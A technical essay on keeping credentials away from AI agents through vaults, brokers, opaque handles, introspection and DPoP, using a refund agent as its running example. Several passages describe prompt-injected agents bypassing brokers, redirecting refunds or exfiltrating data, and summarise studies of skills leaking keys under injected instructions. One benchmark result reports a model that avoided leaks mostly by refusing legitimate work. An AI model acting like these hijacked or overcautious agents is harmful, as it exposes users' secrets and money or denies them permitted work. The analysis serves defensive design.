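Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a service in which a developer stores a credential once and names the vault when starting an agent session. If the agent uses an MCP server, Anthropic attaches the token to that connection. For other programs in the sandbox, an environment variable holds a placeholder, and a proxy replaces it with the real secret when a request leaves the sandbox. The developer can list the hosts that may receive the secret and restrict the replacement to request headers. Anthropic recommends this restriction where possible, because agents often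 build the body of a request from the material they read.

OpenAI offers a very similar service, in which developers must list exact host names and the proxy supplies secrets only over HTTPS. Anthropic rechecks stored credentials during a session, so deleting one affects agents that are already running. But deleting a credential at OpenAI does not stop a running session, and the developer must also revoke the original token with the provider that issued it.

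Placeholders don't work for every program. Some clients, such as AWS clients, use the secret to sign the request. If they have only the placeholder, the signature is wrong. Other programs exchange a stored secret for a session token. Anthropic warns that its proxy changes only outgoing traffic, so the session token arrives in the sandbox in plain text.

According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, the firewall adds a credential to an encrypted request by terminating the encrypted connection itself, rewriting the request and sending it on. The sandbox has to trust a certificate authority that the firewall controls, or programs inside it would reject the connection. The firewall can therefore read all traffic to the services for which it supplies credentials.

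These products keep secrets out of the sandbox, but their rules are much simpler than Hartman's. For requests from a sandbox, Anthropic and OpenAI select credentials by host. If the shop's refund token is in one of these vaults, the proxy will attach it to a $900 refund on order 2291 just as it would to the $40 one. Vercel can also check the path, method, query and headers, so it could limit the token to refunds on order 1187. It can't check the amount, which is in the body, but it can forward the request to a proxy the developer runs. In the system Cloudflare (2026) describes, the developer writes the function that attaches the credential, and that function could also check the amount.

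### The broker as a target

Hartman uses LiteLLM to illustrate the danger of storing many secrets together. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that connects applications to many AI providers and holds the API keys for them. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes researchers at the security company Sonatype, who pointed out that an attacker who compromises LiteLLM can take valuable secrets without breaking into any of the providers.

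The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua, which a criminal group called TeamPCP had compromised. LiteLLM ran Trivy whenever it built its software, and always fetched the latest version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that every build step shared one environment, which contained permanent passwords for publishing new releases. They believe the compromised scanner read those passwords.

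On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the packages were available for about 40 minutes. They searched each machine for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, and sent what they found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Hudson Rock, a security company, later obtained a 153 GB archive of the stolen data and traced it to 2,488 corporate domains. Hartman's figures for the campaign are higher, at over 300 GB and about 500,000 corporate identities.

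The details of the theft only partly support Hartman's view that it proves what happens when one process holds too many long-lived keys. LiteLLM says the attack didn't affect customers who ran its official gateway image, because that image used fixed versions of its components. Hudson Rock linked 118,829 of the stolen files to automated build machines. Companies had therefore left many of the stolen keys in files and environment variables on ordinary machines, a practice that brokers are meant to replace.

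LiteLLM's second compromise, in October 2026, is a better example of the objection. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to an experimental platform on which the company's agents prepared code changes. The platform held a token with no scope limits, belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. On 27 May someone accidentally published the platform's master key in a public repository. The company noticed, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an intruder used the key to enter the platform and took the owner's token.

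The intruder then collected more tokens from the build system, used the owner's token to turn off the release repository's protection, and published a malicious version on 21 October. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports about 49,000 downloads. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that this time the malware also tried to read the database where LiteLLM gateways store their credentials, but the researchers who found the code couldn't tell whether it had succeeded anywhere.

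A broker is a less valuable target if the keys it holds have narrow permissions. The platform only needed to propose code changes, so a GitHub App without administrator rights could have supplied its tokens. An intruder who stole the app's private key could still have tampered with code in the repositories it covered, but could not have turned off the protection on releases.

Posta admits that agentgateway's token store is also a high-value target, and proposes encrypting the tokens, keeping the master key in a separate key-management service, and requiring another component to authorise each decryption. A stolen copy of the database would then be unusable, but an attacker who controlled the running proxy could still read each token as the proxy used it. Infisical recommends putting the broker on a different machine from the agent, because when programs share an operating-system kernel, a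 single kernel flaw can expose one program's secrets to another.

Without a broker, the same keys are usually stored in more places, and nobody is sure where all of them are. This matters after a theft, because a company can replace everything at once more easily if it keeps all its keys in one system. Aqua replaced its credentials after an earlier break-in it disclosed on 1 March, but did not revoke all the old ones at once. It believes the attacker may have used an old credential that still worked to steal the replacements.

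### When the broker goes down

If a broker fails, every agent that depends on it may stop. Hartman accepts this and requires the broker to refuse requests whenever the policy component, the delivery component, the vault or the audit log is unavailable. If only the approval service is down, low-risk requests still go through. In an emergency, two people acting together can bypass the policy component for 30 minutes. The broker still logs what happens, and a review must follow.

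With minting, agents call services directly, but they still need the broker to issue new tokens. Hartman lists minting as having no single point of failure, which is true only until the agents' tokens expire. If tokens last 60 seconds, every agent would lose access within about a minute of the broker going down. Longer lifetimes would let agents keep working through an outage but would also give a thief more time.

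Strict refusals can lead people to work around the broker, which Hartman counts as a serious threat in its own right. An engineer who can't issue refunds during an outage may paste a permanent key into the agent's settings and forget to remove it. Delay also tempts people to bypass the broker, though less strongly. If a proxy adds 30 milliseconds to each call, an agent that makes 300 calls loses nine seconds, so Infisical advises placing the broker close to the agent.

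### Going around the broker

A hijacked agent may try to call a service directly, but most such calls fail without a credential. The agent might still find a key in a configuration file or in another program's memory, or use an issued token in ways the broker can't see. An attacker could also put their own key in the injected instructions, so that the agent copies customer data into the attacker's account on a service the company allows.

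For this reason Hartman wants the network to enforce use of the broker. Firewall rules can block the agent from connecting directly to the services the broker covers, and the company's DNS can resolve those services' names to the broker's address. Infisical's Agent Vault uses the `HTTPS_PROXY` environment variable to route traffic. This is convenient, but a hijacked agent could ignore the variable, so the network also has to block other routes.

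Pluto Security tested this on Anthropic's managed agents. Removing the proxy settings inside the sandbox didn't let an agent bypass the broker, because the sandbox had no DNS of its own and a firewall blocked every direct connection. However, the default configuration didn't restrict where the agent could connect through the proxy, so the agent could still send data almost anywhere unless the developer changed the setting.

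Vercel also allows all connections by default. A rule that attaches a credential to certain requests doesn't block other requests, which reach the service without the credential unless the developer adds a final rule to reject them. If the developer also permits a range of IP addresses, programs can connect to those addresses without passing through the credential rules.

Network controls are hardest to apply on a developer's own computer, where agents run alongside the developer's other programs, so a company may have to rely on detection there. It can compare each service's log with the broker's and investigate any call that has no matching entry. It can also plant fake keys that no legitimate program should use, and treat any attempt to use one as a sign of a break-in.

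## Opaque handles: giving the agent a reference instead of a token

When every call has to pass through a broker, the agent can hold an opaque handle instead of a token. The handle is a random reference that the agent sends to tell the broker which permission it wants to use. The broker can turn the handle into a credential, but it has no use anywhere else.

The broker generates the handle from random bits and keeps the terms of the permission in its own database, so the handle contains no information about what it permits. With 128 random bits per handle, an attacker making a million guesses a second against 1,000 valid handles would need about 10²² years on average to find one.

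### Strings that look like handles

An opaque access token is the easiest credential to confuse with a handle. In *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, a draft of the next version of OAuth, Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026) tell clients to treat every access token as opaque, meaning they shouldn't try to read it. The string may still be a JWT, which contains its own terms, or a reference that the resource server uses to look the terms up. Engineers usually use "opaque access token" to mean only the reference. Such a token can look exactly like a handle, but pay.example accepts it, so a thief who copies it can make refunds.

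Like a handle, the placeholders in Anthropic's and OpenAI's sandboxes don't work as credentials at pay.example. But a placeholder stands for a secret, which the proxy will supply to an approved host as many times as the agent requests, whereas a handle stands for one permission with a set action, target, expiry time and number of uses.

| String | Where the terms are | What accepts it | Result if a thief sends a copy straight to pay.example |
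|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque handle | In the broker's database | The broker | Rejection |
| Opaque access token | In the authorization server's database | pay.example, after a lookup | A refund |
| JWT access token | In the token itself | pay.example, after checking the signature | A refund |
| Placeholder | In the proxy's settings | The proxy, which replaces it | Rejection |

### How a server checks an opaque access token

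The lookup has a standard, RFC 7662. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), the resource server sends the token to the authorization server and asks about it. If the support agent had an opaque access token, pay.example would send something like this:

```
POST /introspect HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example
Authorization: Bearer (pay.example's own credential)
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

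token=k8Zr4WqTn0...
```

The authorization server would reply:

```
{
  "active": true,
  "scope": "refunds:write",
  "aud": "https://pay.example",
  "exp": 1796468400
}
```

Only `active` is mandatory. A value of `true` generally means that this authorization server issued the token, that nobody has revoked it, and that it hasn't expired. The resource server has to authenticate itself, because an attacker could otherwise submit guesses until one came back as active. For a token that is unknown, expired or revoked, the authorization server returns only `"active": false`, without a reason.

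Introspection makes revocation much faster than it is with a JWT that the server checks by itself. If the authorization server revokes the token at 10:10, the next request fails, whereas the JWT would keep working until 11:00. However, introspection adds an extra request to every tool call. Richer lets the resource server cache the reply, but with a five-minute cache, a revoked token can work for up to five more minutes, so highly sensitive systems may prefer no cache.

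None of this identifies the sender to pay.example, so an opaque access token is still a bearer token unless something else ties it to its owner. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, also point out that "introspection" is nearly the opposite of what happens, since the server learns about the token by asking another server. They prefer opaque tokens where a token should disclose as little personal information as possible. A thief who finds one in a log can't read a customer's name in it but can still use it.

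### A refund through a handle

Suppose the broker has approved the $40 refund on order 1187. It creates a handle, gives it to the agent runtime and stores a record. The field names here are only illustrative:

```
{
  "handle_hash": "9f2c41...",
  "caller": "spiffe://shop.example/agent/support/session-481",
  "action": "refund.create",
  "target": "https://pay.example/orders/1187/refunds",
  "max_amount": "40.00 USD",
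  "expires": "2026-12-05T10:05:00Z",
  "uses_left": 1,
  "credential": "vault:pay-example-refunds"
}
```

The database contains a hash of the handle, so someone who steals a copy of the database doesn't get working handles. The last field contains the location of the real token, which stays in the vault.

To make the refund, the runtime opens a connection to the broker, proves its workload identity, and sends the handle:

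```
POST /redeem HTTP/1.1
Host: broker.example
Content-Type: application/json

{"handle": "hdl_7Qm2xV9c...", "amount": 40.00}
```

The broker hashes the handle and finds the record. It checks that the caller on this connection is session 481, that the time is before 10:05, that one use remains, and that the amount is no more than $40. It then reduces `uses_left` to zero, fetches the token and sends its own request:

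```
POST /orders/1187/refunds HTTP/1.1
Host: pay.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGci...
Content-Type: application/json

{"amount": 40.00}
```

When pay.example replies, the broker passes the result to the runtime, which adds it to the model's context but never receives the real token.

The agent's message has no field for an order number, and the broker takes the address from its own record, so a model that has read a hostile tracking page can't redirect this handle to order 2291. pay.example also doesn't have to count uses or support a limit on the amount. As with any proxy, though, these limits no longer apply if someone steals the real token from the vault.

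### Why the agent shouldn't hold the token

Anything that enters a model's context or a runtime's memory may leak, and whoever finds a leaked token can use it at the tool server. They can't do that with a handle because it works only at the broker, which also lets the broker check every use. Checking every use is an old security principle called complete mediation, which Surapani and colleagues contrast with issuing a broad credential when the agent starts and implicitly allowing whatever follows.

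Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, trace how an API key can spread after a user pastes it into a chat. The key goes into the model's context, and from there into the saved conversation, execution logs, the agent's long-term memory, code the model writes, and error messages. Many of these systems are built to store and retrieve text, and deleting the original message doesn't delete the copies.

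The best evidence on how often this happens comes from agent skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that people download to extend an agent. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 skills, 10% of those on SkillsMP, a large marketplace. They used keyword searches and code analysis to narrow these to 3,156 that might mishandle credentials. They then ran each one in an isolated container with the coding agent Claude Code and fake keys, each traceable by a unique marker. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with a hostile instruction hidden in the material it read.

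A skill went on to review if it showed signs of a leak in at least two of the ordinary runs or at least one of the hostile ones. Three reviewers read the 1,427 skills that met this test and cleared 907, which had sent credentials only where their documentation said they would. That left 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. The reviewers judged 437 of them to be carelessly written and 83 to be malicious.

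Of the 1,371 problems in the careless skills, 1,007 involved exposed information, mainly through debugging statements that print or log a value. In a normal program this output appears on the developer's screen, but an agent runtime adds it to the model's context, where anyone who can question or hijack the agent may be able to retrieve it. One skill for Google Workspace printed both its access token and its refresh token, and the researchers extracted them with an injected instruction. Another 110 problems came from insecure handling, such as passing secrets on the command line, where other programs on the machine can read them.

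The 3.1% is a share of published skills, so a package nobody installed counts as much as a popular one. The paper also reports that 466 of the 520 skills leaked during normal execution, which doesn't match its own breakdown. It classes 237 as behaving normally until they received a hostile instruction, which leaves 283 that leaked without an attacker, still a large number.

Handles would have made the printed secrets nearly harmless, since a handle in a transcript can't be used at Google. They would have given less protection against malicious skills. Chen and colleagues found 68 skills that sent credentials to an attacker's server. A stolen handle would be useless there, but a malicious script could redeem it from inside the agent's environment, where the script runs. Handles wouldn't have helped with the 107 skills whose developers had written keys directly into the files, because those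 developers had bypassed any broker before the agent started. After they removed the keys, copies survived in more than 50 independent forks.

Models also give away credentials when someone asks convincingly. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tests agents with phishing messages. When the task explicitly called for authentication, leak rates for sensitive information ranged from 19.9% to 76.7% across models. When agents worked more autonomously, every model leaked less, but mostly by refusing legitimate work. The leak rate for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, but its false refusal rate rose from 6.6% to 88.3%, which would make it of little use to a shop.

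The most effective trick against almost every model was a site without an encrypted connection. Ordinary software checks for this reliably, so a broker can always refuse to send a secret over plain HTTP, without relying on the model to detect the problem.

### The WIMSE argument

The same concern came up at the IETF in June 2026, when its workload identity working group, WIMSE, was discussing the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which applies existing identity standards to agents. The 1 June version recommended short-lived credentials but did not specify which part of the agent could hold them.

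On 3 June, Yaron Sheffer posted a review to the WIMSE mailing list asking for an explicit rule that the language model must not have access to the agent's cryptographic credentials. Sheffer argued that the model is the part most vulnerable to prompt injection, and that a hijacked model could leak or misuse the credentials. Sheffer wanted the architecture to require this separation instead of leaving it to each developer.

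Bu (2026) replied in agreement and proposed a stronger separation. A separate component that enforces policy would hold the signing keys and handle token exchange and proofs of possession. The model or runtime would send it a constrained request, which the component could reject. Even if an attacker took over the model's planning, the component would still apply its own, narrower rules.

In the version of 6 July, Kasselman and colleagues added a rule that the model must not have access to the agent's credentials or to any credentials it may need for tools. Sheffer had asked only about the agent's own credentials. By September the working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version.

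The new rule is easier to satisfy than Bu's proposal. A runtime can keep a bearer token in memory, add it to each request and still comply, as long as the model never sees the token. An attacker who runs code in that runtime can still copy it. Bu's proposal also keeps the credential out of the runtime, as a handle does. Sheffer also questioned the use of words like "MUST" in a document that its authors then described as informational, so even the weaker rule may not be binding.

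### Does the secret stay out of reach?

Kenney and colleagues tested this on their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. Code in the agent's sandbox names a connector, such as the one for GitHub, and the vault adds the credential to the request outside the sandbox. This hides the credential as an opaque handle would, but a connector isn't quite an opaque handle because it stands for a whole service connection instead of one permitted action.

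The researchers first had their code ask GitHub for the current user without supplying a credential. GitHub returned an authenticated identity, so the vault had added a credential. They then looked for that credential from inside the sandbox. Its 20 environment variables contained no secrets, and none of 12 common credential files existed. Three echo services, which send back whatever they receive, returned no credential. A call to OpenAI's API failed for lack of authentication, so the vault had not sent the GitHub credential there either. All 16 checks came out as expected.

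One call failed because an economic-data service expected its key in the URL, while the vault had been set up to send it in a header. The key stayed secret, but the service rejected the call and the agent couldn't do its work. Somebody has to configure a broker with the place where each API expects its credentials, and keep that configuration up to date.

A vendor's sixteen checks of its own system show that the design can work, but they don't show how well it stands up to a determined attacker. For example, the researchers didn't test an approved service that an attacker had taken over, and they didn't test redirects. If an approved API redirects a request to another host and the broker follows with the credential still attached, the other host gets the credential.

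### Who may redeem a handle

If the broker accepted a handle from anyone, the handle would itself be a bearer token, just one used at a different server. A thief who found one in a log before it expired could redeem it. Redeeming the $40 handle would only send the intended refund to the intended customer, but a handle for reading customer records would be much more valuable to a thief.

This is why the record names a caller. The broker compares that name with the identity on the connection and rejects anyone else, even someone with a copy of the handle. It should also return the same error whether a handle doesn't exist, has expired or belongs to another caller because, as Richer explains for introspection, a more specific error would reveal the system's internal state to an attacker.

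But the caller has to prove its identity, and if it does so with a secret held in the runtime's memory, an attacker who runs code there can copy that secret along with the handle. A sandbox provider can avoid this by recognising the agent from its network connection instead of by a secret. Elsewhere, engineers can keep the signing key outside the runtime. Each session also needs its own identity, because if all of a shop's agents share one, a handle that leaks from one agent works for all the others.

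Corvic's connectors are just identifiers, but random handles help when one session holds permissions for several tasks, even if the broker checks the caller. Randomness stops a sub-agent with one handle from guessing another and redeeming it under the shared identity, which it could do if handles had names like `refund-1187`.

### What a hijacked agent can do with its own handle

Checking the caller doesn't stop a hijacked agent, because the agent is still the right caller. It can redeem every handle it has for any use that handle's record allows. The limits in the record are the only protection, and the agent can choose anything the record doesn't fix.

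Suppose the refund API also accepts an optional bank account for the payment, and the broker forwards that field without checking it. The handle still covers one refund of $40 on order 1187, but a hijacked agent can send the money to the attacker. An email permission is harder to restrict. The record can fix the recipient, but the agent has to write the message and can include another customer's address in the text.

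Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding their vault, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum of 25. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12, and a connector with too many permissions from 20 to 15. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, but the pattern is as expected, because hiding a credential does little about bad requests that use it properly. A record with a narrow action and target would reduce the damage further, though someone has to write a sensible record for each kind of call.

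### Secrets in the reply

A broker can keep a token out of the agent's request and still expose it to the agent in the response. Some APIs have a debugging page that returns the headers it received, including the credential, and error messages may do the same. In the Corvic test, the echo services returned nothing because they weren't on the vault's list of approved destinations, so the result is little evidence of whether an approved service with such a page would leak the token.

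Secrets can still reach the agent even if the broker searches each reply for the token it has just used and removes it. The search misses the token if the service encodes it differently, for example in Base64. It also misses secrets that are new to the broker. If an agent asks a cloud service to create an API key, the new key is the whole content of the reply, and a search for known secrets won't find it.

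It is safer to decide in advance which parts of a reply the agent needs and have the broker drop the rest. For a refund, the agent might need only the status, the amount and a reference number. If the reply contains a new credential the agent will need later, the broker can store it in the vault and return another handle. Both methods require someone to describe each API's replies and update the description when the API changes. If the agent reads free text, such as support tickets, the broker can't easily drop anything. The tickets stolen from Cloudflare contained customers' API tokens, and an agent that read those tickets would have had the tokens in its context.

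### Delay and exposed traffic

Handles add the usual delay of a proxy. The broker's capacity also limits how much work the agents can do in total, which Hartman lists as a weakness of proxying. A $40 refund uses very little capacity, but for an agent that moves large video files, broker capacity may be the largest cost.

The broker also receives the content of each call, which at the shop includes customers' names, addresses and complaints that it previously had no reason to handle. It needs to read some of the content to enforce a limit on the refund amount, but it doesn't have to store it. A log of handles, decisions and reference numbers is usually enough for an investigation. An attacker who controls the broker can also falsify results, for example by reporting a successful refund as a failure so that the agent requests another.

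For large transfers, the broker can issue a short-lived token instead. Most of the content then bypasses the broker, but the runtime again holds a usable token in memory.

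## DPoP: signing each request with a key bound to the token

A token in the runtime's memory is much less useful to a thief if pay.example accepts it only from someone who also holds a particular private key. Proof of possession is evidence that the sender of a token holds the private key bound to it. A token is sender-constrained if the server accepts it only with this evidence.

The evidence is a digital signature, a short value the sender computes from the message and a private key that nobody else has. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact message, but can't use the public key to sign anything.

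Fett, Campbell and colleagues defined DPoP in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, which the IETF published in September 2023 as RFC 9449. With each ordinary HTTP request, the client sends a small statement about that request, signed with the key bound to its token. They designed DPoP mainly for apps in web browsers and on users' devices, where the certificates that mutual TLS needs are awkward to use. An agent runtime can use it too, because it adds only one HTTP header to each request.

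### Binding the token to a key

The runtime first makes a key pair. It then asks login.example for a token in the usual way, with an extra header, `DPoP`. This header contains a proof, which is a short JWT that includes the public key and that the runtime has signed with the private key. After checking the signature, login.example computes a SHA-256 hash of the public key, known as its thumbprint, and puts it in the token's confirmation claim, `cnf`:

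```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "support-agent",
  "aud": "https://pay.example",
  "scope": "refunds:write",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796468400,
  "cnf": {"jkt": "0ZcOCORZNYy-..."}
}
```

Apart from `cnf`, this is the same one-hour refund token as before. A thief can read the thumbprint but can't replace it without invalidating login.example's signature. If the token is opaque, pay.example gets the thumbprint from the authorization server's introspection response and does the comparison itself.

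The authorization server labels a bound token with the type `DPoP`. It may instead return an ordinary `Bearer` token, even if the client sent a proof. A client that doesn't check the type would continue without protection, so Fett and colleagues require clients that depend on the binding to discard a `Bearer` response. A company can also register a client as always using DPoP, and the authorization server must then refuse any token request from it that has no proof.

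The authorization server binds a refresh token to the DPoP key only if the client has no credentials of its own, as is common for an app on a laptop. If the client does have credentials, the server relies on those instead, which lets the client change its key without losing its refresh tokens. But a thief who takes both the refresh tokens and the client's credentials from a supplier like Drift could make a new key pair and request access tokens bound to it.

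A thief can also attack before a token is issued, by stealing the one-time code that the client exchanges for it. The authorization server sends this code when a person approves access in a browser, and whoever exchanges it first chooses the key bound to the token. To keep a thief from choosing the key, the client can include its own key's thumbprint in the original authorization request, in a parameter called `dpop_jkt`. The server will then accept the code only with a proof from that key.

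### The proof for one refund

To refund $40 on order 1187, the runtime sends the token with a new proof:

```
POST /orders/1187/refunds HTTP/1.1
Host: pay.example
Authorization: DPoP eyJhbGci...
DPoP: eyJ0eXAi...
Content-Type: application/json

{"amount": 40.00}
```

Decoded, the proof has a header and a block of data, followed by a signature over both:

```
{
  "typ": "dpop+jwt",
  "alg": "ES256",
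  "jwk": {"kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256",
          "x": "l8tFrhx-...", "y": "9VE4jf_O..."}
}
{
  "jti": "q7Xv0mT2cLr9sWbA",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://pay.example/orders/1187/refunds",
  "iat": 1796465040,
  "ath": "fUHyO2r2..."
}
```

The public key is in `jwk`. The `jti` is a random identifier that no other proof should share, `htm` is the HTTP method, and `htu` is the address without any query string (the part after a question mark). The `iat` field shows that the runtime made this proof at 10:04. The last field, `ath`, is a hash of the access token. Without it, an attacker could use a proof that the runtime made for one token with another token bound to the same key, perhaps one with a higher refund limit.

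First, pay.example checks the token as it would check a bearer token. It must also make twelve checks on the proof, in any order:

1. The request has no more than one `DPoP` header.
2. The header contains a single, well-formed JWT.
3. The JWT has all the required fields.
4. Its type is `dpop+jwt`.
5. It uses a public-key signature algorithm that pay.example accepts.
6. The signature is valid for the public key in `jwk`.
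7. `jwk` does not contain a private key.
8. `htm` matches the method of the request, POST.
9. `htu` matches the address of the request.
10. If pay.example has given the client a nonce, the proof contains it. (A nonce is an unpredictable value that the server chooses.)
11. The proof is recent enough.
12. `ath` matches the token, and the thumbprint of the key in `jwk` matches the token's `jkt`.

The type check stops an attacker from passing off a JWT that the same key signed for another purpose as a DPoP proof. The signature check proves little by itself, because the proof supplies its own public key and anyone can make a key pair. The thumbprint comparison connects that key to the token. If a developer forgets this comparison, a thief can use a stolen token with a new key, and the developer may not notice because legitimate requests still succeed.

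### A stolen token

Suppose a thief finds the token in a log at 10:05. If it were a bearer token, the thief could use it to request refunds for the next 55 minutes. Because this token is bound to the runtime's key, the thief also needs a signed proof for every request. If they sign the proof with their own key, its thumbprint doesn't match the token. If they put the runtime's public key in the proof instead, they can't produce a valid signature.

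A malicious tool server also gains little. If the agent sends labels.example the same token it uses at pay.example, the accompanying proof is for an address at labels.example, so pay.example will reject it. Fett and colleagues consider this more robust than limiting a token's audience, which they say has proved too cumbersome for many deployments, even though two of them co-wrote RFC 8707, the standard for requesting an audience. The audience is still worth setting because it also protects the token at servers that don't check DPoP.

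### A stolen token with its proof

A thief may also get the proof, for example from a log that records every header. They can then resend the request from any computer, but only to the same address with the same method, so they can't use the proof for order 2291.

Fett and colleagues require servers to accept a proof only for a limited time, preferably seconds or minutes. If pay.example allows 60 seconds, a proof created at 10:04 expires at 10:05. Very short limits cause failures when clocks disagree. With a 60-second limit, pay.example would refuse every request from a runtime whose clock is 90 seconds slow.

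Within the time limit, pay.example can record each `jti` and refuse any repeats. At 1,000 requests a second and a 60-second limit, the server has to remember 60,000 identifiers, which take up less than 2 MB if it stores a 32-byte hash of each. As with single-use tokens, sharing the record between machines is harder, and Fett and colleagues accept that this may not always be feasible.

The `jti` can't also be used to recognise a legitimate retry, because the runtime should sign a new proof with a new `jti` for each attempt. To recognise one, pay.example needs a separate identifier for the refund.

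### Proofs made in advance

The signer chooses the time written in a proof, and it doesn't have to be the real time. At 10:04, malicious code in the runtime could sign 56 proofs, one for each minute until the token expires at 11:00, and send them to an attacker along with the token. Each proof would become usable when its minute arrived. Neither a short time limit on proofs nor a record of used identifiers prevents this, because each proof has a different time and `jti`.

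Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a work computer and copies them to another machine to avoid the bank's audit controls. The server can then verify only that the sender has a proof, but not that the sender has the key.

Each of the 56 proofs contains the access token's hash, so they all become useless at 11:00, and the attacker can't prepare more for a token that doesn't exist yet. A stolen refresh token doesn't extend the attack much. The attacker could prepare a proof for the refresh request, since that proof contains no token hash, and might receive a new access token, but would have no proofs to use with it. Fett and colleagues therefore advise against long-lived access tokens on servers that don't use nonces. With a five-minute token, the attacker could prepare only five minutes' worth of proofs.

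Nonces solve the problem more directly. If pay.example requires one, it refuses the first request and supplies a value:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: DPoP error="use_dpop_nonce"
DPoP-Nonce: t4Kx9pQm...
```

The runtime signs a new proof that includes this value and repeats the request. If pay.example changes the nonce every few minutes, code that ran at 10:04 can't have prepared a proof for 10:30. Once a client has received a nonce, the server must also refuse any proof from that client that lacks one, or the attacker could leave the nonce out.

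The refused request adds a round trip. After that, pay.example can put the next nonce in each successful reply, so a busy client rarely has to repeat a request. Several requests can use the same nonce at once, as long as the server keeps recording `jti` values until the nonce expires. The server can also put its time in the nonce, so that wrong client clocks don't cause problems.

Agents will probably have requests refused for lack of a valid nonce more often than most programs. Each server has its own nonces, so an agent that calls 30 tools on 30 servers may have 30 requests refused. An agent that waits ten minutes for a manager's approval may also return with an expired nonce. A nonce doesn't help if the attacker's code is still running in the runtime, because that code can sign each new value as it arrives.

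### The order is signed but the amount isn't

A DPoP proof covers a request's method and address, but not its body or other headers. Fett and colleagues left these out deliberately. Software between the client and the server often changes a message in harmless ways, so both sides would have to agree on a standard form for every part in order to sign all of it. They rely on the encrypted connection to protect the unsigned parts.

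In the refund request, the address contains order 1187, so the proof is valid only for that order. The $40 is in the body, which the proof doesn't cover, so the proof would also be valid for any other amount.

Encryption protects the body only between the two ends of each connection, and many companies decrypt traffic at a gateway or firewall before passing it on. Suppose an attacker controls the gateway in front of pay.example. When the refund request arrives, the attacker changes the body to `{"amount": 900.00}` and forwards it. All twelve checks succeed, and the nonce is correct. The record of used identifiers doesn't help either, because pay.example has never seen this proof before.

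The API's design determines how much of a request the proof covers. If pay.example took refunds at `/refunds`, with the order number in the body, the proof would cover neither the order nor the amount. A proof for `GET /customers?email=ann@mail.example` would work for a request for any customer's record, because `htu` leaves out the query string.

With MCP, the proof fixes even less. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the current specification for MCP over HTTP, gives each server one address and makes clients send every message there by POST. If the shop's refund tool were on an MCP server that accepted DPoP, the call would look roughly like this:

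```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: tools.example
Authorization: DPoP eyJhbGci...
DPoP: eyJ0eXAi...
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: refund_order
Content-Type: application/json

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "refund_order",
            "arguments": {"order": 1187, "amount": 40.00}}}
```

A DPoP request to a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is hypothetical, since MCP's authorization rules currently specify the `Bearer` scheme. The proof for every call to the server at `https://tools.example/mcp` would contain that URL and the method `POST`. An attacker at the gateway could therefore take the proof from a call that looks up a parcel and attach it to one that refunds $900 on order 2291. Until the revision of 28 July 2026 removed the option, clients could also open a stream with `GET`, so the method at least distinguished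 that request from the others.

The `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers repeat part of the body so that gateways can route a call without reading all of it. A server that reads the body must reject the request if the headers and body don't match. The attacker can still pass this check by changing both, because DPoP signs neither.

An attacker can exploit this gap only by intercepting a request or obtaining a fresh proof that the server hasn't yet recorded. Someone who finds a token in last week's logs can't use it. DPoP still limits the attacker at the gateway, who could copy a bearer token and use it from anywhere until it expired. With DPoP, they have to wait for the agent to send a request and then alter it. But an agent that makes 300 calls to one MCP address in an afternoon gives them many opportunities to do this.

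### Signing more of the request

The most obvious remedy is to add a hash of the body to the proof. RFC 9449 allows extra fields, so the shop and pay.example could agree on one:

```
"https://pay.example/claims/body-sha256": "Wk3v8..."
```

The attacker can't remove or change this field without breaking the signature, and a body with an amount of $900 no longer matches it. But RFC 9449 doesn't define such a field. Every client and server would have to use the same name for it and the same exact method for computing it, and a server that doesn't support the field will normally ignore it. This is practical when one company controls both the client and the server, but much less so when an agent discovers a new tool at run time.

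HTTP Message Signatures, which the IETF published in 2024 as RFC 9421, offer a standard way to sign more. The sender chooses which parts of the request to sign and lists them in a header. To cover the body, the sender puts a hash of it in another header, `Content-Digest`, and signs that:

```
Content-Digest: sha-256=:Wk3v8...:
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@target-uri"
    "authorization" "content-digest");created=1796465040
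Signature: sig1=:pR7n2...:
```

The signature covers the method, the full address with its query string, the token and the body. The server has to require all four, or an attacker could use a signature that covers fewer. It also has to hash the body it received and compare the result with `Content-Digest`. RFC 9421 doesn't specify how the server finds the right public key, so the client and server still need rules that connect the signature to the token. A legitimate gateway can also cause a failure if it rewrites `40.00` as `40`, because this changes the hash even though the amount is the same.

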